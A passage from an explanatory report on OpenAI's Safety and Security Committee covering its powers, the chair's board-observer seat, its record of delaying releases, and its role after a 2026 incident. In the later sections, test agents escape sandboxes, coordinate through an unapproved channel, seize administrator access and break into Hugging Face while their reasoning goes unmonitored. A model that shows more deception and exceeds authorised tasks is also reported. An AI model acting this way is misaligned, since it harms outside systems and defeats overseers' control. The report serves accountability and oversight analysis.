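OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares to the public would not by itself remove any of the committee's powers. Those powers come from the nonprofit's consent, its contract with the company and the agreements with the two states. The California terms do not make them, or the nonprofit's control through its Class N stock, depend on who owns the company's ordinary shares.

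However, the company and the nonprofit could change the committee's rights while preparing for an offering. The California memorandum protects each underlying document differently.

- **The mission-only rule** is in Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend that article. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission itself or to weaken the Class N shares, but a narrower amendment to the rule might not trigger this notice.
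- **The approval right** is in the contract. OpenAI must send material amendments to the attorney general "promptly", which may mean after they take effect. If an amendment materially reduced the committee's authority, paragraph 11 would also require a warning beforehand.
- **The committee's other authorities** are in the written consent. The nonprofit's board could presumably change it by resolution, after advance notice of any material change.

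Investors could not make any of these changes without the nonprofit's board, but they could demand them as a condition of buying shares. Most of the directors who would consider that demand also sit on the board of the company selling the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after an offering.

Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate. They cannot remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, so a committee member they voted off the company's board would keep a seat on the committee.

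A stock market listing might also let more shareholders sue. Delaware law allows shareholders of a public benefit corporation to challenge how its directors balance profit against the public purpose, but in a private company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion in stock. Once a company lists on a national exchange, $2 million in stock is enough. The suit would have to target the directors, and a court would have to accept that the mission-only rule falls within this right to sue. Shareholders could not use such a suit to enforce the California memorandum.

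If OpenAI goes public, it may also have to disclose the missing contract. American securities rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts, though it may redact parts of them. An agreement that lets a committee outside the company block its products would probably count as material. According to Aguilar and Bracy, OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork by July 2026. Their coalition has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. They also warned that the commission had proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

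## What can the chair see and do as an observer on the company board?

As chair of the committee, Zico Kolter is an observer on the company's board. He may attend every board meeting and read nearly everything the directors read, but he cannot vote. He can use this access to learn early of a release that worries him, but only the committee can stop it.

Before October 2025, Kolter had a larger say in the business because the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI at management level, and he had a vote on that board like any other director. The restructuring gave the company its own board, and the terms with both states bar the committee's chair from being a director on it.

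### What the clause covers

Under paragraph 10 of the California memorandum, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. The chair has "full observation rights" to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything "regularly shared" with the board, and any other material shared with the board that relates to AI safety and security.

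Delaware's version is paragraph 8 of its statement. The Delaware Department of Justice summarises it in almost the same words, but refers to information shared with the company's "directors" instead of its "Board". The difference could matter if executives briefed two or three directors privately before a meeting, because they would arguably not have shared that information with the board.

Kolter is entitled to the board's regular business papers as well as its safety information. Press accounts made this right sound narrower. O'Brien wrote that he would have access to what the board learns about AI safety decisions, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also mentioned only safety and security information. If directors routinely see sales forecasts, so does Kolter. From a forecast based on releasing a new model in March, he would learn in January that executives have a reason to resist a delay.

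Kolter might not receive one-off papers on subjects other than safety. For example, if executives sent the directors a memo about a contract that promises a large customer early access to a model, the company could class the memo as commercial and not send it to Kolter. He would still hear about the contract if the board discussed it at a meeting, but not if the directors approved it by written consent without meeting. Paragraph 10 doesn't specify who decides whether a paper relates to safety.

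Kolter's right to attend committee meetings may be more useful than it looks. Paragraph 16 requires the company's board to have committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. Only independent directors can be members, which excludes Altman, but Kolter can attend all three. At the compensation committee, for instance, he could find out whether executives' bonuses depend on launch dates. However, in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees exist.

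The same review rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" with the observer clause because Kolter was still chair and "presumably has observation rights". The May 2026 testimony it quotes from him in Musk's lawsuit is about delayed models, not the observer seat. Kolter does not appear to have said publicly how often he attends or whether he speaks.

### How an observer differs from a director

American courts have said little about board observers. The main decision is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines, offered shares to the public without disclosing that the manufacturer had defaulted on a government loan. A Chinese bank later auctioned the manufacturer's assets, and Tibet's share price collapsed. Investors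 sued, among others, two non-voting observers on Tibet's board, chosen by the investment bank that had arranged the offering.

The investors relied on Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes directors and people "performing similar functions" liable for false statements in the document offering the shares. That document warned that the observers might "significantly influence" the board. The trial judge thought this could be enough, since such an observer arguably had more influence than a director with a single vote.

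The appeals court disagreed, two to one. The observers had no vote, their loyalty was to the bank, and Tibet's shareholders couldn't vote them out. The majority compared them to an outside investment analyst, who may sway a board by reputation but has no power over it.

Kolter's position on the company's board is similar in all three respects. He has no vote, his loyalty is to the nonprofit, and the company's shareholders cannot remove him. But the decision concerned liability for a share offering and did not settle what observers may do in general. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland M&A Update* (2019) described observers' legal status, rights and obligations as unsettled and advised companies to agree on them at the outset. Kolter's rights therefore depend heavily on the wording of the clause that grants them.

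| | Company director | Committee chair as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | One vote on each board decision | None |
| Calling a meeting | Depends on the bylaws, which usually let the board's chair or a set number of directors call one | No such right in paragraph 10 |
| Fiduciary duty | Care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, though only the mission counts on safety and security | Care and loyalty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves |
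| Inspecting records | Delaware law lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose related to the role | Receives what the company shares with its board, with no right in paragraph 10 to search further |
| Removal | By the nonprofit's board or, within limits, by a two-thirds shareholder vote | Not by the company's shareholders; the nonprofit's board could presumably name a new chair, who would take over the seat |

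*Obasi* could become directly relevant if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company's directors would risk liability for errors in the offering document, while Kolter could argue that he was only an observer. That argument would be weaker for him than it was for Tibet's observers, who had no formal powers, because he leads a committee that can halt the company's products. The Third Circuit noted that the title of observer would not have protected those observers if the offering document had said they had powers like a director's. A court might still find that the power to halt products belongs to the committee and is too narrow to make its chair resemble a director. Courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, would not have to follow *Obasi*.

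OpenAI has had a board observer before. After Altman's return in November 2023, Microsoft took a non-voting seat on the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the whole business. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its ties to OpenAI. It said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary.

Microsoft's observer was there to monitor its investment, whereas Kolter attends on behalf of the charity that is supposed to restrain the business. Microsoft could also give up its seat whenever it liked. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that Kolter would have a seat, and it can't withdraw that seat on its own. Kolter also chairs a committee that can block a release, which Microsoft's observer didn't have.

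### Whether the directors can send him out

Companies often reserve the right to exclude an observer from part of a meeting or withhold some of the papers. One common reason is legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential. A company can lose this privilege by sharing its lawyers' advice with an outsider. Another reason is a conflict of interest, as when the directors are planning a negotiation with the investor who sent the observer.

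Paragraph 10 states no exception for either. It gives the chair "full" rights at "all" meetings. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the terms the parties agreed to, so OpenAI would have trouble relying on an unwritten exception. The company may have its own rules for observers, or a confidentiality agreement with Kolter, but it could not use these to give him fewer rights than it promised California.

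Privilege has become a more pressing issue since California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The company's lawyers will presumably brief its board on the defence, and they may worry that California could demand to see advice given in Kolter's presence. That risk is probably smaller than it would be with an investor's observer, because Kolter is a director of the nonprofit that controls the company, and courts often let a parent organisation and its subsidiary share legal advice without losing privilege.

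A conflict of interest would be harder to manage. If the committee halted a release and the company's directors met to decide whether to contest the halt, Kolter would hear them prepare their case against his own committee. An ordinary observer agreement might let the directors ask him to leave, but paragraph 10 gives them no basis for that. He would also have a good reason to stay, because he could hear whether the directors were keeping to the mission-only rule or talking about revenue.

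Still, he has a right to attend meetings, not conversations. Directors who wanted to discuss the halt without him could telephone one another.

### A launch date the chair thinks unsafe

Suppose the company's board meets on 1 March to discuss launching a model on 20 March. The board papers mention a test in which the model switched off a monitoring tool in a few runs. Staff consider the problem fixed, but Kolter thinks the fix needs another month of testing.

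As an observer, Kolter can read the papers before the meeting and listen to the executives' case for launching on 20 March. It is less certain that he can argue against it. Kirkland & Ellis noted that observers typically take part in board discussions, but paragraph 10 mentions only attending. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, would probably let him speak, since refusing would look bad if the launch went wrong. But Kolter couldn't insist on speaking, propose a later date, vote against 20 March or call a second meeting.

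If the directors approve the date, Kolter has 19 days to take the matter to the committee. The committee can ask leadership for the full test reports, withhold its approval, or require another month of testing before any release. He can't order the delay himself, because paragraph 11 gives that power to the committee, not its chair. He would have to persuade the other members, some of whom may have just voted for the launch as company directors.

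If executives went ahead despite a halt, the nonprofit's board would decide whether to sue or to remove the company's directors, and Kolter has one of that board's 11 votes.

The observer seat mainly gives the chair more time and a second source of information. Without it, he might not learn the launch date until leadership briefed the committee, perhaps a few days before the release. He can also compare what executives tell the company's board with what they tell the committee. If the board papers describe the monitoring problem as fixed but the committee's briefing describes it as under investigation, he can ask about the discrepancy.

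The observer right is of little use unless Kolter can tell the committee what he learns, and paragraph 10 doesn't address whether he can. This matters most for Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026 "to support safety oversight" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Like Kolter, Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board. But the clause covers only the chair, so it gives Christiano no right to attend the company's board meetings or receive its papers, and he can't stand in when Kolter is away.

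### What the board papers leave out

Kolter's right to information covers what reaches the company's board, which is a small part of what the staff know. Executives decide most of what goes into the board's papers. If an engineer finds a worrying result and a manager judges it minor, the directors and their observer may never hear of it. Sometimes the executives don't know about a problem either. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and during that week Kolter could not have learned of it even from complete board papers.

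The nonprofit can also get information under paragraph 13 of the California memorandum. The company must give it access, at no charge, to employees, advanced research and AI models when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

This right is stronger than the observer's in one respect. An observer receives documents already prepared for the directors, whereas the nonprofit could ask to question the engineer or have an outside expert test the model. However, the right belongs to the nonprofit, so Kolter might need its board's support to use it if the company were reluctant. Access to research must also preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, a condition the company could cite to contest a request. The detailed terms are in a separate services agreement that OpenAI has not published.

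The two rights would work best together. Kolter can't ask for a test result he has never heard of, but a vague sentence in a board paper might prompt him to ask for it.

### Whether he would do better with a vote

The argument for keeping the chair off the company's board is about loyalty. A company director must take investors' interests into account, but Kolter has to consider only the nonprofit and its mission. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that directors who hold both roles would find it difficult to keep them apart, even if they were well-informed, conscientious and acting in good faith.

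This advantage is smaller than it seems, because even if Kolter were a company director, the mission-only rule would bind him on the questions his committee handles. His independence helps more with related matters. A director who approved a budget in January that depended on a spring launch might find it awkward to vote for a halt in April. Directors may also disagree about whether a decision concerns safety at all, and Kolter can take a position on that without any duty to the shareholders who would gain from a narrow definition of safety.

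A vote would also add little to Kolter's power. At least nine other people sit on the company's board, so one more vote would rarely change the result, and the committee's power to halt a release matters far more. By not being a director, Kolter mainly loses the ability to inspect the company's records himself. A director who distrusted a summary could ask for the underlying records and go to court if the company refused, while an observer would have to work through the committee or the nonprofit.

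Another risk of attending without a vote is that if Kolter stays silent while the board discusses a launch, executives may take his silence for agreement and treat a later objection from the committee as a change of mind. The attorneys general could have reduced both problems without making him a director by giving the observer an express right to speak and to inspect the company's safety records.

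## Has the committee ever delayed or stopped a release?

The committee has delayed some releases, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. The published parts of his testimony don't name the models, and there is no public evidence that the committee has ever permanently stopped a release. OpenAI has also announced several delays as its own decisions, including one for a model that apparently never came out. There is no known account of the committee being involved in those delays.

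### The o1 review

The committee's first known review was of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In its September 2024 post announcing the committee's independence, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety tests and the criteria the company used to decide whether o1 was fit to launch. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment.

A reviewer who sees both the criteria and the results can ask whether the pass mark was too low, as well as check whether a model passed. OpenAI didn't disclose whether the committee raised any such question, asked for another test or wanted to delay the release.

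The timing makes o1 a poor guide to how the independent committee works. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, three days before the date of the written consent that sets out the committee's powers. If the committee reviewed o1 before that launch, Altman and several employees were probably still members. If it reviewed o1 afterwards, it could only have affected the full version, which came out in December.

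### Kolter's interview and his testimony

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

He was more open about the problems the committee considers. He mentioned people using models to design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), agents that leak data after reading malicious text, and chatbots' effect on mental health. Any of these could have been the reason for a delay.

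Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter gave a number when he appeared for the defence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and helped to fund it, accused them of betraying the charity for personal gain and of putting profit ahead of safety.

Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to pages 2169 and 2170 of the trial transcript, quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that "many other times" the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, and that this had also "wound up actually causing a delay". He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

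The two formal requests seem to have led to delays, since Kolter described the others as delays "as well". But in the words that Not For Private Gain quotes, he gave no model, date, reason or length for any of them. The quotation omits some words between the formal requests and the requests for data, and the full transcript could contain more detail.

Reporters at the trial didn't give those details either. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered it live for The Verge, reported the two formal requests without naming a model. They wrote in their headline that the committee had formally delayed releases, which is a little stronger than Kolter's own word, "requested". KTVU's local television report, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, focused on Kolter's account of OpenAI's safety teams and didn't mention the delays.

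### How far to rely on the testimony

Kolter's count of two delays is probably right. He gave it under oath, in a case where Musk's lawyers had strong reason to challenge him. The other committee members and the executives who received the requests would know if it was wrong. He also seems to have had little reason to risk inventing the delays, since a vaguer answer would have served OpenAI nearly as well.

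His assessment of how well the process works deserves more caution. Kolter chairs the committee, so he was describing his own work, and reporting that executives had resisted or ignored him would have been awkward for both him and OpenAI. His testimony also answered one of Musk's main accusations. KTVU quotes him telling the jury, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He could speak only from the information he had received, much of which came from the company's leadership.

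The trial did not settle whether he was right. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, so neither had to decide whether OpenAI had put safety first.

The absence of pushback is the hardest part to interpret. Executives may accept that the committee has the last word, or the requests may have been easy to grant, for instance because a launch date was still flexible or the staff already wanted more time. Kolter was speaking only of occasions when the committee acted, so his answer would not cover any case in which members decided against asking for a delay because they expected executives to resist.

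It also means that, as of May 2026, nobody has tested the committee's power against an unwilling company. The legal questions about who wins when the committee and the chief executive disagree have apparently never come up.

Kolter again spoke of requests, as he had with O'Brien, although the California memorandum says "require". He may just be describing an order politely. A chair who expects to keep working with the same executives has good reason to ask first, even if he could insist.

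But the word may also be exact, particularly if the committee made its requests before October 2025. Until then, it held its authority to delay a release "along with the full board", so it may have had to ask. According to the testimony, the committee made the two requests within about 20 months of becoming independent, and more than half of that period came before the agreements with the attorneys general.

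This weakens one of the more favourable findings in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. The group rated OpenAI "compliant" with the clause that lets the committee require safety measures or halt a release, and the only evidence it gave was Kolter's testimony. If both requests came before the memorandum, they show how the committee worked under the earlier arrangement. Even if they came afterwards, the fact that OpenAI granted a request doesn't establish that it would have obeyed a requirement.

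The group found the testimony encouraging but noted that it lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who signed the review, had told O'Brien in November 2025 that the new commitments might matter a great deal or might turn out to be "just the words on paper". Two delays make the second possibility less likely but don't rule it out.

Kolter's testimony also weakens the case for keeping all of the committee's work confidential. As OpenAI's own witness, he gave the number of formal requests in open court, with no obvious harm to the company. There can be good reasons to withhold some details, such as a security flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed, but once a delayed model has been on sale for several months, it is hard to justify keeping its name secret.

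### Why two requests are hard to interpret

Whether two is many or few depends on how many releases the committee reviewed. If it reviewed 10, it formally asked for a delay in at most 20% of them, and if it reviewed 50, at most 4%. OpenAI released well over a dozen models between September 2024 and May 2026, but it has promised the committee briefings only on "major" releases and hasn't defined the term.

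Kolter also said two "times", which doesn't necessarily mean two models. The committee could have asked twice for more time on one difficult release, or held back several related models with a single request.

Even the exact rate at which the committee asks for delays would be ambiguous. A committee that seldom asks for one may be inattentive, or it may oversee staff who find and fix problems before it sees them. Executives may also allow more time for testing because they know the committee will ask about it, in which case the count understates the effect of the committee's power. A high rate could likewise come from a strict committee or from careless staff.

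The reasons for a delay would be much more informative. Suppose the committee delayed a launch by five days so that staff could finish a laboratory study the Safety Advisory Group had already requested. That would be sensible supervision, but the company might well have waited anyway. Now suppose the advisory group had cleared a model and the chief executive had approved it, but the committee delayed the release by a month because Kolter noticed that the tests had underestimated what the model could do. That would show that the committee can catch a mistake everyone below it has missed, which OpenAI's published procedure makes difficult. Kolter's testimony is compatible with either case.

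The length of each delay also matters. A few days cost OpenAI almost nothing, but two months could let a competitor launch first or upset a large customer. Only a delay of that length would test whether OpenAI gives up revenue when the committee asks it to.

The informal delays may add up to more than the formal ones. It is unclear whether Kolter's "many" refers to all the committee's questions or only those that held up a model, but either way the questions were apparently more common than formal requests. For example, the committee might read the test results and ask how a model behaves with a tool the staff didn't try, which would delay the launch while someone ran the test.

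Requests for more data that delay a release could be the committee's most useful work, because they are easier to make than requests for a delay, and executives can agree to them without conceding that a model is unsafe. But reviewers' requests for data cause delays in any organisation. Nobody has to record a decision to delay, so an attorney general who later checked the committee's record might find only an email asking for data and a launch date that moved.

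A count of delays also leaves out the models that the committee let through. Not For Private Gain points to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose release some critics claim broke California's AI safety laws. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee reviewed or objected to that release. If the critics are right, the committee either missed the problem or accepted it, which could reveal more about the committee than a delay would.

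### Delays that OpenAI announced itself

OpenAI has publicly delayed models for safety reasons at least three times since the committee became independent. The company announced each delay itself and may have made the decisions without the committee.

In July 2025 OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run and modify. The week before the launch, Altman announced on X that it would be delayed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he said the team needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after a delay of about three weeks.

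Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave a reason for special care: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or add a safeguard if people misuse it, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. A committee that can halt releases therefore has more reason to scrutinize an open-weight model than almost any other kind.

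This delay could be one of Kolter's two. It came within the right period, and confidentiality would explain why Altman didn't mention the committee. But the facts fit just as well if the researchers wanted more time and Altman agreed. The Decoder reported only Altman's and Clark's explanations. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), also records the postponement as the company's decision.

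The next public delay came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI warned that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development and strengthen testing and security before any release. OpenAI attributed the decision to its Preparedness Framework, and a White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI released Astra in September.

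On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

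Persistence helps an agent get around a broken link or a missing file, but it becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. According to Reuters, the Journal also reported that the model had shown more deception in tests and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So the grounds were mainly about alignment, or whether the model does what its developers intend.

The Preparedness Framework's thresholds don't cover such behaviour, and the committee's power to go beyond them exists for cases like this. But Beaumont attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to the company. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) gave the same account, including Jain's assurance that OpenAI wanted the model to be safe in its own tests and in users' hands.

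News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. The Associated Press described a delay, while the Otago Daily Times headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggested that OpenAI had abandoned the release. The second description seems more accurate so far, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and does not appear to have released GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may be the clearest public example of OpenAI stopping a finished model for safety reasons.

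No known source shows that Paul Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks before, influenced the decision. OpenAI also faced several other pressures, including a meeting of AI executives with President Trump the next day and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Model | Date | Who decided | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | The committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment | Good for the review, which OpenAI announced; none for a delay |
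| Unnamed (two formal requests) | Before 12 May 2026 | The committee asked for a delay, and the company apparently agreed | Good for the number, which Kolter gave under oath; none for the models, reasons or lengths |
| Unnamed (requests for data) | Before 12 May 2026 | The committee asked for data, and launches slipped | Fair, from the same testimony, with no figure beyond "many" |
| Open-weight model | July 2025 | The company, as Altman announced | Strong for the delay; none for a part played by the committee |
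| Astra | August 2026 | The company, citing its Preparedness Framework | Strong for the delay; none in the announcement for a part played by the committee |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | The company, as Jain explained | Strong for the decision; none for a part played by the committee |

The two Astra decisions came after Kolter's testimony, so neither can be among the delays he described. Of the delays that OpenAI itself announced, only the open-weight model's could be one of them.

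OpenAI's silence about the committee is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. OpenAI sometimes mentions the committee's work, as it did with o1, and it might have wanted to credit an independent body with holding back GPT-6.1. But the public learned of the committee's two formal requests only because of a lawsuit, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about others. The committee may also have supported the GPT-6.1 decision without having to ask for it, in which case it would not have used its power.

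### The missing annual report

The October 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission, and this would be an obvious place to include the committee's record. The first report was therefore due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet published one, and none appears to have come out by early December.

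That may not be a breach. OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year can come out some weeks after the year ends, as most companies' annual reports do. That argument becomes weaker the longer the report takes.

The promise is stricter than the law in Delaware, where OpenAI is registered. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The company does not have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it. Without the agreements, OpenAI could have kept its account of the mission private and taken until late 2027 to write it. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes an annual report to shareholders and the public as a general duty of public benefit corporations, but Delaware law does not impose that duty.

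A report could still satisfy the agreements without revealing much about the committee, because it only has to cover the company's progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee required safety measures or delayed models, how the company kept the committee informed of security incidents, and what the committee did in response.

The group expects the nonprofit's charitable giving to feature prominently instead, since OpenAI has been most willing to discuss that part of its work. Bret Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gives this some support. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have had the committee in mind.

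OpenAI could answer most of the open questions in a page by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed during the year and how many it delayed. It could add the reason for each delay and its length once the model is released. OpenAI has not published even the numbers. Until it does, outsiders may learn more from California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, which could bring out some of the committee's records if the state's lawyers ask for them and the judge agrees that they are relevant.

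## What did the committee do about the 2026 agent incidents and the release of Astra?

OpenAI briefed the committee on emergency security controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and said the committee was overseeing the investigation. OpenAI's August technical report included no findings or requirements from the committee. OpenAI also didn't say who approved restarting its largest training run that month or releasing Astra in September. The committee may have reviewed both decisions in private.

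### From the first warning to disclosure

The agents, models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves, were being tested on how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 took part in the attack.

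Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The statements about the committee come mainly from the post in which OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident and from its later updates to that post.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet; an internal team notices | None |
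| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in progress; they advise that it need not stop | None |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system; they rebuild it and tests resume | None |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | None; OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 to 20 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI connects it with its own agents | Unclear when it learned |
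| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | OpenAI says it is briefing the committee regularly on new controls |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report | OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the review |
| 28 July | OpenAI publishes further findings | OpenAI says it will go through the completed review with the committee |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the technical report | OpenAI says the work has been "subject to review" by its usual safety bodies |

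The warning in late May doesn't seem to have reached many people. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the message channel or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the staff who answered the June alert had also traced it. If those leaders didn't know, the committee is unlikely to have heard about it from them. OpenAI had promised committee members regular contact with safety staff in 2024, so they could have heard about it that way, but there is no public sign that this happened.

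The committee's best chance to change the outcome came between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI had opened a formal security incident and had evidence that agents had seized control of one of its systems. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, withdrew the exposed credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the software, but the agents still tended to look for a way out, and on 8 July they reached the internet again through a different flaw.

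A reviewer with two days to consider the restart might have asked why the agents had done this and whether anything was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it didn't run them on these tests, so nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

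A committee of part-time directors could not have stopped the break-in once it started. The agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling several of its clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It realised on 20 July that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, because credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

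Agents were still active inside OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. Some ran on an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, and they regained administrator access using material left by earlier agents. OpenAI has said that Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident. This episode doesn't contradict that, because the related model had different later training and acted only within OpenAI's own systems. But anyone reviewing Astra's release would have wanted to know about the episode.

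### What "oversight" of the investigation meant

In its 21 July post, OpenAI wrote that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls "and their impact". OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only the day before, so the committee can't have had many briefings. Still, if members heard how much research the controls were delaying, they could judge whether executives were putting safety ahead of speed, as the mission-only rule requires.

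Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was conducting the review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before.

Oversight could mean that the committee set the questions, read drafts and interviewed engineers, or only that its members listened to a presentation. OpenAI's update of 28 July suggests the more limited role, at least for the conclusions, because OpenAI promised to take them to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

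OpenAI's August report doesn't show whether the committee accepted the investigation's conclusions or asked for changes. OpenAI wrote that the teams handling the incident reported regularly to executive leadership. On the last page before the table of events, it added that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and then described the committee's general role.

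OpenAI also limited the report to technical lessons. When it published, it was still reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave in training and testing, including the practices that shaped its response before the break-in. It had therefore not yet settled who knew about the warnings and why they went no higher, which is the question a board committee is best placed to ask.

Briefings can easily mislead. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work on the family of models mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI later found another version from that family still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July. If staff had told the committee on 24 July that the shutdown was complete, they would have believed it, but it would have been false.

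### Outside investigators

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the incident and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

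However, they were studying the agents, not the management. Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own part. OpenAI defined the incident even more narrowly, as 7 to 13 July, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title. That definition excludes the June decision to let a test continue.

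OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. OpenAI said CrowdStrike was assisting its outside lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps an expert's work confidential.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The July inquiry was not fully independent, since OpenAI led it and OpenAI's own committee oversaw it.

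The assessments that METR and three other organisations began inside OpenAI in November 2026 could also help by catching problems earlier. The August investigators had to reconstruct events after the damage, whereas assessors already inside the company might notice something like the May message channel before it causes harm. It is uncertain whether this would have helped in May, because OpenAI's own staff did notice the channel and the failure came at the next step. The new assessors will need to report problems to someone with the authority to act, and the committee is an obvious candidate.

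### The pauses in August

That summer, immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August without giving its dates. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

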